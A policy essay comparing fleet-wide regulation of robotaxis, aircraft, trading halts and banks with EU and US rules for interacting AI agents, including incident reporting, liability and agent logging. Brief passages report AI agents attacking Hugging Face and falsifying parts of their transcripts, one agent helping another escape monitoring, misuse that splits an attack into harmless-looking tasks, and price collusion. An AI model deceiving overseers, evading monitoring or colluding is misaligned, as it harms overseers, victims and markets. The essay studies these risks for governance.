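The DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It made the order public six days later. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the agency as finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The DMV added that the November incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction.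 Engadget describes the May pause as voluntary, so the agency and the press differ on how much of the first response was Waymo's choice.

The DMV could act at once because it found an imminent hazard. For less urgent reasons, it must give 30 days' written notice before it suspends or restricts a permit. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has addressed the deficiencies.

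The regulation also lets the DMV go further and immediately suspend every car covered by an open federal recall of the driving software. For a fleet that shares the same software, this could end the whole service. Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the ban, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, but it continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

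California's order applies only within the state, although Waymo uses the same software elsewhere. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Otherwise, each state would have had to use its own powers, or the federal road safety regulator would have had to intervene. A recall applies nationwide, but the June recall let the cars return to freeways once they had received an update, which proved insufficient.

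Waymo had sent software updates to its fleet by 23 November, according to The Verge's transportation editor, Andrew Hawkins, in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). The ban was still in force in late November, and no end date had been made public. Waymo says it is working with the DMV to resume the service and is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

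### Why a good average did not settle the matter

Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. According to Scripps News, the company's data also show that its vehicles have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. In March, Waymo had claimed 88% for San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* likewise found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

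Under the regulation, an imminent hazard is an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. These figures do not measure that likelihood, so the DMV had to judge freeway construction zones in particular, and how likely another incursion was before engineers found the fault.

An average can conceal such a condition. Suppose a human driver's risk is 1 unit per mile, and a robotaxi's is 0.05 on ordinary roads but 100 in a closed construction zone. If the robotaxi drives one mile in 10,000 in such a zone, its average risk per mile is

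(9,999 × 0.05 + 1 × 100)/10,000 ≈ 0.06.

The fleet is still 94% safer than human drivers overall, but a worker in the zone faces a hundred times the normal risk from each car that comes through. The worker also gains little from the passengers' safer rides.

The average counts crashes, so it leaves out near misses. If three cars enter a closed zone and nobody is in their way, the serious-crash rate does not change. Waymo had been on freeways for only a year, so most of its record probably comes from slower streets. Hawkins points out that remote assistants are less useful at freeway speed. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels over 60 metres in the two seconds an assistant might need just to look at the screen.

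The failed repair may have mattered most, because a regulator could reasonably expect an update to fix the problem after the first incidents. Three cars with updated software then made a similar mistake together, which suggested a remaining flaw in the fleet rather than bad luck with one car. The average does not measure whether a company can find and correct such a flaw.

A fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. If a fleet drives five times as far and its crash rate per mile falls by 40%, the number of crashes triples.

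### Aircraft: rules for pairs and rules for types

Aviation regulators use relational constraints called separation minima, which set how close two aircraft may come. In US airspace, controllers using radar typically keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Closer to airports, 3 nautical miles is often enough. Whether 35,000 feet is a safe height for an aircraft depends on where the others are, so only someone who can see the positions of both aircraft in a pair can check the rule.

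The minimum separation between two aircraft can depend on which one is in front. A small plane needs a larger gap behind a heavy airliner than the airliner needs behind the small plane, because the airliner leaves stronger turbulence. If the controller's plan fails to keep two airliners apart, the collision-avoidance equipment on both coordinates its instructions so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. Uncoordinated instructions could send both aircraft the same way.

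The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other part that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive may require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure, and an owner who ignores it breaks the law on every flight. A fault found in one aircraft can therefore lead the FAA to impose requirements on hundreds of owners, most of whom have seen no fault in their own.

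The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much a regulator's choice of measure matters. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive, but it only added instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Boeing began to rewrite the software while the rest of the fleet kept flying.

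The FAA also used its TARAM method to estimate the risk of leaving the design unchanged. It estimated about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years, according to the analysis a congressional committee released in 2019. The agency judged that the new instructions would reduce this risk enough until the software fix was ready. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same flight-control software activated, and 157 more people died.

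China grounded the type the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for a grounding that day. It ordered one on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents. There had been no further crash in those three days, so the agency was responding to signs of a common cause. The order lasted until November 2020, when a new directive set out the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly passengers again, including software that compares readings from two sensors.

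In both the MAX and Waymo cases, the regulator first relied on a repair that left the fleet in service, then stopped some or all of the operation when the failure recurred. This staged response avoids needless groundings, but if the repair is inadequate, people find out only through a second failure, which in the MAX case killed 157 people.

A regulator can ground only some aircraft of a type if it knows which ones share the suspected fault. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded only the MAX 9s with that kind of panel, about 171 aircraft, until airlines had inspected them. In 2019, the suspected fault was in software that every MAX carried, so a narrower grounding would not have worked.

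### The Flash Crash and the halts that followed

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9% at its lowest. This Flash Crash resembles the overloaded database because programs that each kept to their own rules caused harm in combination.

According to the joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator, an investment firm started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts traded in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next. Such a rule normally prevents one seller from overwhelming the market.

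High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. If volume rises to 50,000 contracts a minute, a 9% limit lets the program sell 4,500 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived. The program stayed within its limit throughout, but other programs could raise that limit by trading more.

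The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Researchers still dispute how much the selling program was to blame. A British trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included fake orders on the day of the crash.

The market-wide halt in force at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow, so it never took effect. Regulators and exchanges lowered the threshold and added halts for single shares:

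| Halt | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close. | 15-minute stop, except near the end of the day |
| Market-wide, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20%. | Trading ends for the day |
| Single share | The price stays at the edge of a band, usually 5% for large companies, for 15 seconds. | Stop of at least five minutes |

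The price band for a single share follows its average price over the previous five minutes, so it restricts sudden jumps but permits a slow decline. A slow decline can still trigger the market-wide rule, because that rule's reference point stays fixed all day. On 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 fell by more than 8%, which would have halted trading under the first level of today's market-wide rule.

### Do halts calm trading or hasten selling?

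A pause in trading gives people time to check whether a price reflects news or a malfunction, and to bring in buyers. The five-second stop in 2010 is the standard example in favour of pauses. But traders know the threshold in advance, so if the market is down 6% and a halt comes at 7%, anyone who needs cash that day has a reason to sell immediately. Those sales can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

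*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall to a set threshold, can make a halt more likely. As the market approaches the threshold, the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and hit the second within minutes. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it opened, including the pause. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

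The United States had a different experience in March 2020. Fear of the coronavirus set off the 7% halt on four days, but the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had helped to design or operate the system, so they were not neutral judges.

The thresholds may explain part of the difference. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end the day's selling in China, compared with 13 in the United States. But the two markets also have different investors and rules, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without a halt. The evidence suggests that a badly placed threshold can speed up selling, but it doesn't show that a well-placed one always calms it.

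Halts on single shares can also interact. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they can't calculate that value reliably when some of the shares have stopped trading. Each halt followed its own rule, and together they helped push some funds' prices far below the value of their baskets.

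### Supervising one bank and supervising the system

Halts address problems that unfold in minutes, but a banking crisis can build up over years. In traditional bank supervision, called microprudential supervision, a supervisor checks that each bank has enough capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses. This approach can make a crisis worse when many banks respond to the same loss.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and must hold capital of at least 8% of its assets. If it loses 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 7, a ratio of 7.1%. It can get back to 8% by selling 11.5 of its assets and using the money to repay debt, which leaves capital of 7 against assets of 87.5. This is sensible for one bank, and its supervisor would approve.

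Now let 20 similar banks do it at once. The sales push down prices, and the 87.5 that each bank still owns loses 2% of its value, or 1.75. Capital falls to 5.25 and the ratio to

5.25/85.75 ≈ 6.1%.

All 20 banks are further below the minimum than before they sold anything, and each now has a reason to sell more.

Macroprudential supervision, which spread after the 2008 financial crisis, addresses the financial system as a whole. Supervisors impose extra capital requirements on the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. They also test how many banks would be in trouble at once in a recession. In many countries, a public committee can set a further capital buffer that banks build up while lending is booming and may use when conditions worsen. In March 2020, the Bank of England's committee cut this buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could absorb losses without reducing lending.

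Relaxing requirements when banks are making losses can be safer for the group, because it removes the pressure on all of them to sell at once. A supervisor looking at a single bank would be unlikely to do this. The drawback is that the committee has to recognise a dangerous boom early, when banks are profitable and most look healthy, and it may face strong objections to acting.

### Trigger, target and authority

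| Measure | Trigger | Target | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on robotaxis | The DMV finds an imminent hazard. | One company's cars in California | The state DMV |
| Aircraft separation | Two aircraft are about to come too close. | Those two aircraft | Air traffic control |
| Airworthiness directive or grounding | An unsafe condition is likely in other aircraft of the design. | Every aircraft with that design or part | The national aviation regulator |
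| Trading halt | The price moves by a preset percentage. | One share or the whole market | Exchanges, under rules approved by the SEC |
| Capital buffer | A committee sees risk building up. | All banks in a country | The central bank or another public body |

Trading halts can be automatic because everyone agrees on the price and a false alarm usually stops trading for only a few minutes. The DMV had no comparable number to show that three robotaxis in a construction zone justified a statewide ban, so it had to interpret what happened, and its decision can stay in force for months. When a mistaken stop would be very disruptive, regulators tend to want evidence of a cause, which takes time to collect while the fleet keeps running.

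These measures also differ in what they target. A directive applies to every aircraft with the defective design, whichever airline flies it. The DMV's order applies to one company's permit, so if two robotaxi companies bought the same faulty driving software, an order against one would leave the other's cars on the freeway until the DMV acted again. A trading halt applies to all traders, however carefully they trade.

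A regulator's authority rarely covers exactly the fleet or market that needs regulating. Aviation comes close because national regulators recognise each other's certificates and share accident findings, although in 2019 they disagreed for two days about whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. US shares trade on many exchanges, and the market-wide halt works only because all of them stop together. If one stayed open, sellers would go there.

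### When stopping is itself dangerous

An order to stop is safest when the systems already have a safe place to stop. A grounding takes effect before the next take-off, so aircraft in the air can land normally. By contrast, when the US authorities closed their airspace on 11 September 2001, about 4,500 aircraft in the air needed a runway, and Canada took in more than 200 of them. A regulator that plans to stop a fleet in motion therefore needs spare capacity elsewhere to receive it.

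Robotaxis have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose emergency officials order 100 cars out of a district with four exit streets. If they split evenly, each street receives 25 extra cars, which take about four minutes to clear a junction that can pass one every ten seconds. A fire engine coming the other way could meet them there. Telling the cars to stop where they are would be quicker, but it could block the streets completely.

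A trading halt prevents people from selling but doesn't remove their need for cash. An investor who owes money by the end of the day may sell something else, such as foreign shares, pushing down prices in a market that was calm. Exchanges limit this danger by keeping most halts short and announcing the rules in advance.

People who lose a service also look for a substitute, which may be more dangerous. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated led to about 1,500 more road deaths within a year. The freeway ban could have a similar but much smaller effect, since Engadget expects it to change the length and cost of Waymo rides compared with Uber or Lyft. If Waymo's figure of 95% held on freeways, a passenger who switched to a human driver would face 20 times the risk of a serious crash per mile.

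That comparison supports the narrowest restriction that removes the hazard. If California had barred Waymo only from freeways with scheduled roadworks, for example, the company's cars could still have met short-notice lane closures and traffic breaks on other freeways. That ban would have relied on the cars to recognise situations that they had failed to recognise before.

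## How far do AI laws reach interacting agents?

California could take a whole robotaxi fleet off the freeways with one order because a single company held the permit. Similarly, AI laws attach duties to an AI system or model and to the firms that build or use it. When agents from several firms cause harm together, each firm may have met its own duties, and it can be unclear who has to investigate, report or pay.

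### The system, its provider and its deployer

The European Union's AI Act regulates most AI systems according to the purpose their provider intended. The provider is the firm that develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or help run a power grid.

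| Duty | Who has it | How far it covers harm between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Manage foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Provider of a high-risk system | Includes interaction if it is foreseeable |
| Monitor the system in use (Article 72) | Provider of a high-risk system | Includes interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |
| Follow instructions and watch for risks (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Limited to what the deployer can see |
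| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Mainly the provider | Covers the agent a person meets, not the agents behind it |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (Article 55) | Provider of a very capable or widely used model | Concerns one provider's model |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty covering agents as a group. It requires a firm that sells an agent for managing a power grid, for example, to analyse how that agent interacts with other AI systems. But suppose thousands of separate agents that charge electric cars when power is cheap all start at once. The charging agents are probably not high-risk, so their providers wouldn't have this duty, and the grid agent's provider couldn't see why demand jumped. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Quebec AI research institute Mila who also works at Microsoft, points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent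 AI Systems* that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share the results of these analyses.

Article 9 raises a different difficulty. Firms now use common protocols that let their agents work with other firms' agents, so a provider can hardly call such contact unforeseeable, but it can't test every combination of agents. Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, or a partner with different goals.

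In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidelines that in some cases treat several AI systems as one. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, systems that jointly have a material influence on an individual decision count as a single system when the provider assesses whether they are high-risk. The same applies to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank might use one agent to collect a loan applicant's documents, another to estimate income and a third to recommend a decision. The provider couldn't exempt the first agent by arguing that it only collects files.

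This works because the three agents serve one purpose. Shopping agents that all switch to the same insurer have no joint purpose, so the guidelines would not treat them as one system. Nugteren therefore wants the Commission to consider whether an agent could also become high-risk by passing a threshold of autonomy. This would depend mainly on whether the agent starts work unprompted and which tools it can use. The change would bring more agents under Article 72, but autonomy is still a property of one agent, and the German petrol stations' software may have needed very little of it to keep prices high.

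The Act applies even less to physical fleets. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU product laws, and for most purposes the Act does not apply directly to their AI, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved machinery into the same category. Only a few of the Act's articles will now apply directly to AI in machines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main AI requirements for a fleet of warehouse robots will come from machinery law instead, and the Commission has until August 2028 to adopt them.

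### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly based on how many businesses and people use it. This criterion is one of the few in the Act that take the size of a group into account, and it suits common-cause failures, in which agents from different deployers fail together because they share a model.

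Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nugteren reports that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies providers should evaluate, and techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents among the safeguards. A provider could, for instance, test whether copies of its model fix prices in a simulated market, but this would not reveal behaviour that appears only when the model interacts with a competitor's.

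As evidence of the gap, Nugteren cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when each worked separately. However, the experiment tested misuse, in which an adversary deliberately combines the models. It supports testing models in combination, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary agents cause harm when they interact.

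The Code's rules on responsibility also apply within each company. Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). If two providers' models interact badly, each provider may have assigned all four without putting anyone in charge of the interaction.

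### Reporting an incident that has several causes

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 2, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most.

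In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply these rules. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft guidance assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. They want it to recognise explicitly that interactions between systems can produce unexpected behaviour, and that harm can build up over many small events.

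The EU AI Act is broader than the draft guidelines that Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe. Its definition of a serious incident covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and it includes indirect causes. Read this way, the Act requires every provider whose high-risk system contributed to a disaster to report it, even if the system worked as designed. Fernández Ashman and colleagues call the guidelines legally binding, but Commission guidelines normally interpret the law without adding to it or narrowing it. Many providers will probably follow them anyway.

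The critics have a stronger argument about the causal link. Take the 50 agents that overload a database with 5,000 requests a second. Suppose that the database helps run a power grid, that the overload causes a blackout, and that every agent is high-risk and has a different provider. Without any one agent, the database would still have received 4,900 requests a second, far above its limit of 2,000. All 50 providers could therefore conclude that their own agent made no difference, and nobody would report the blackout. The guidance could prevent this by stating that a provider must report if its system was one of several that caused the harm together.

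The assumption of a single occurrence matters when harm results from several actions combined. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. They argue that the draft would not clearly make such an attack reportable, because the harm came from the tasks' combined effect.

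Some of their other examples would fall outside Article 73 even with better guidance. Software that prices petrol or trades shares is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither the German fuel market nor a repeat of the Flash Crash would normally trigger a report. Competition authorities and financial regulators have their own powers over these markets. Nugteren also thinks competition law may be the better tool against agents that behave like a cartel.

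Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, since outsiders may notice a pattern that no provider can see in its own logs. The Act lets anyone complain about an infringement, and the amended version allows the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act, to investigate after a complaint. But agents can cause harm together without any firm infringing the Act, which leaves little basis for a complaint.

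In May 2026, the Commission's page on the guidance still had only the draft, and no final version seems to have followed. Spain's AI supervisory agency has meanwhile issued its own guide to incident reporting, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. If other countries do the same, providers could face several interpretations of the same article.

### What the Omnibus changed

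Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the Omnibus came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

According to Cuatrecasas, the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from August 2026. Read literally, Article 73 is therefore already in force. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

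The reporting duty for models with systemic risk kept its start date of August 2025. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the attack. It was at least clear who should report it, because all the attacking agents belonged to one company.

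The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. Nugteren had criticised the split between providers of models, who report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems, who report to national authorities. Under the new Article 75, if one company or group makes both the model and the system, it reports the system's incidents to the AI Office too. Exceptions include many regulated products and some systems of financial institutions.

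If OpenAI sold a high-risk recruitment agent that runs on its own model, one office would now receive all its reports. But if a French start-up builds the agent on OpenAI's model and an incident happens in France, the start-up still reports to the French authorities and OpenAI to the AI Office. If that agent and another firm's agent cause harm together, somebody has to notice that two reports describe the same event.

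The European Union regulation gave the AI Office powers that could help it investigate. The office can inspect premises, order a firm to explain its system and require it to keep relevant data. But these powers cover only the systems the office supervises, and an order to keep data can't recover what a firm has already deleted. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and this guidance could specify how providers should analyse interactions.

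### US state laws and guidance from other governments

California, New York and Illinois each have a law requiring developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define this term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four types of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

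Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable under these laws. The increased risk of catastrophe seemed the hardest condition to meet, and it was not yet public whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it doesn't settle whether they increased the risk of catastrophe.

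None of the four types depends on how many agents took part or whether they communicated. The fourth type concerns a model that subverts its own developer's controls. If one company's agent helped another company's agent escape monitoring, the helper's developer might have nothing to report, because the helper would be subverting somebody else's controls.

Singapore addressed interaction more directly in January 2026, when it published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls it the first government framework specifically for AI agents. According to Nugteren, it notes that interactions between agents can create system-level risks and that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. Compliance with the framework is voluntary.

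UK regulators published a foresight paper on agentic AI in March 2026. It creates no duties, but existing UK laws on data protection, competition and consumer rights still bind firms that deploy agents. Chinese authorities issued opinions on agents in May 2026. In Chinese administration, opinions set policy for government bodies to carry out, but companies generally face penalties only when a law or regulation imposes them.

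### Three companies and a spoiled delivery

Liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens. Srinivasan describes a case in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. The interaction causes harm, although no single agent's output causes it.

Suppose a clinic in California uses X's agent to buy vaccines. X's agent asks Y's agent to arrange "chilled" delivery by Monday, and Y's agent books a warehouse for the weekend through Z's agent. X's documentation defines "chilled" as 2 to 8 °C, but Z's defines it as anything below 15 °C, which suits the wine and chocolate its customers usually store. Y's agent passes on the word unchanged, as Y designed it to. The vaccines spend two days at 12 °C, and the clinic has to throw away $60,000 worth.

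The clinic's lawyers could first try product liability. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable when another firm builds it into a defective product, unless the maker took a substantial part in the integration. Y and Z would argue that their agents are sound components, which would make X the assembler. But X's agent chose Y and Z during the task, without X choosing them itself. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes components are fixed and chosen in advance. The court would also have to accept that an online service is a product, which US courts have not always done.

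Agency law makes a company responsible for what people do on its behalf with its authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the dispute would be about whether company Y was acting for X. X may be responsible for Y's carelessness if X controlled how Y did the work, but usually not if Y was an independent contractor. The clinic might also have to show that it authorised X to buy vaccines but not to choose a warehouse.

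Courts can also hold several defendants liable for the same harm. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z. For an economic loss like this one, California law generally lets the clinic collect the full $60,000 from any one of them. If each had to pay only its own share and Z went bankrupt, the clinic would lose $12,000. But the clinic must first prove that each defendant was at fault. It could argue that Y should have asked for a temperature in degrees, since Y deals with many suppliers and could expect them to use the word differently.

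California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which of the three companies loses this defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, because each developed one of the agents. The larger gap is that AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss among them. X can still argue that it could not have foreseen Z's definition, or that Y was more careless.

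| Legal argument | Evidence the clinic needs | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Component parts | Which version of each agent took part, and how X's agent chose Y's | The agents made the choice in seconds and may not have recorded it |
| Agency | What authority each company passed to the next | The permission may be one vague sentence in a prompt |
| Joint liability | The messages at each handoff | Each firm keeps its own logs, or none |
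| AB 316 | That the defendant developed, modified or used one of the agents | The clinic may not know that Z exists |

Even complete logs may not show what caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI correctly identified the agent that caused a task to fail in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed over 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that one agent was to blame, whereas in the vaccine case the fault lies in a difference between two definitions.

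The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles for consumers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a patient harmed by a spoiled dose could use it, but a European clinic could not use it to recover the price of its vaccines.

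Srinivasan suggests that legislators could reduce the need for evidence by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The clinic would then have to identify only X, and X would have a strong reason to choose its partners carefully and keep logs. But X might protect itself by dealing only with a few large, well-insured firms, which would shut out smaller ones.

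### Identifiers, registries and shared logs

An agent identifier can show which model an agent runs on, which instance it is and which company is behind it. A registry then links the identifier, like a number plate, to someone a court or regulator can contact. In the vaccine case, the clinic could use identifiers to trace Y and Z, but it would need a log of the messages to find out what happened to the word "chilled".

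Some of the technology already exists. According to Srinivasan, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a standard way to record agents' actions and tool calls. But she says no law requires firms to use such tools. She wants regulators to make firms log every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer.

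Identifiers are most useful for agents whose owners want to be found. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had no reason to display one. A website can turn away agents without identifiers, but that does not stop an intruder who finds another way in. Identifiers could still help, since unidentified traffic would stand out more once most legitimate agents used them.

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* proposes model registries, unique identifiers and central incident reporting, and draws lessons from maritime law. But many shipowners register their vessels in countries with lenient rules, and agent developers could do the same unless other countries refused to recognise registries they didn't trust.

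### Costs for privacy and competition

Storing the logs would be cheap, but deciding who may read them is harder. If a company's 10,000 agents each exchange 100 messages a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, they produce 2 gigabytes a day, about the size of a long film.

If someone's personal agent uses the same identifier to book a hospital appointment, apply for a loan and write to a divorce lawyer, anyone who combines the logs knows more about that person than the hospital, the bank or the lawyer does. EU data protection law requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, but investigators would prefer detailed records that last for years. Nugteren proposes that how detailed the logs are and how long firms keep them should depend on the risk, so firms might keep almost no record of a restaurant booking.

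Another way to protect privacy is to give the agent a different pseudonym for every business it deals with. Only the registry could connect the pseudonyms to the owner, and only under a court order. But if ten businesses each had a small problem with the same agent, they could not discover that it was the same one.

Firms could also keep their logs private and deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint with a third party. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log, and recalculating it after any edit would give a different code. A court could therefore check that nobody had altered the log since the deposit, and the third party would never see the messages. The fingerprint can't show whether the log was complete to begin with, so the court would have to check that by comparing it with the other firm's log of the same conversation.

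These laws burden competition mainly through their cost to small firms. If registration, logging and certification cost €50,000 a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with €100 million in sales but 10% for a start-up with €500,000. Exempting small firms would leave a gap, because a small firm's agent can also pass a wrong temperature to other agents. Lawmakers could instead exempt low-risk tasks, whatever the size of the firm.

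Shared logs can encourage the behaviour they are supposed to expose. If competing sellers' agents record every offer in a log that all the sellers can read, each seller's software can match a price cut immediately. Quick matching made price cuts unprofitable in the example of the two petrol stations. A neutral body could hold the logs, or release them only after the prices are out of date. The registry needs a neutral operator too, because a large agent developer running it could delay its rivals' registrations.

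### Five areas for action

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from 2026, places identifiers in a broader programme. It draws on a workshop that the foundation and the Brookings Institution held for 40 experts in Paris. The memo's five areas each face a practical obstacle:

| Area | What the memo proposes | Main obstacle |
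|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent identifiers and model registries | Privacy, and agents whose owners don't want to be found |
| Evaluate | Tests in which agents meet other systems and face conflict, collusion or manipulation | Competitors have to make their agents available |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Agents with different owners have no common authority |
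| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Each firm sees only its own part |
| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards | Insurers avoid losses that arrive together |

Automatic containment requires somebody with the right to cut an agent off. Inside one firm, the operator has that right. Open environments are the least governed of the three tiers that Reid and colleagues describe. There, the cloud companies that host the agents come closest to having it, because they can disconnect any agent on their own servers. A host that disconnected a paying customer by mistake could face a claim for damages, so it would probably want legal protection before letting a program make that decision.

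Insurance has a similar limit. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that AIG and two other insurers want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks. An insurer can pay for one clinic's spoiled vaccines out of the premiums of thousands of others, but those premiums won't cover the claims if a faulty model update spoils deliveries at thousands of clinics in the same week. Insurers can therefore reward firms for preventing isolated accidents, but cover for a fleet-wide failure may be unavailable or very expensive.

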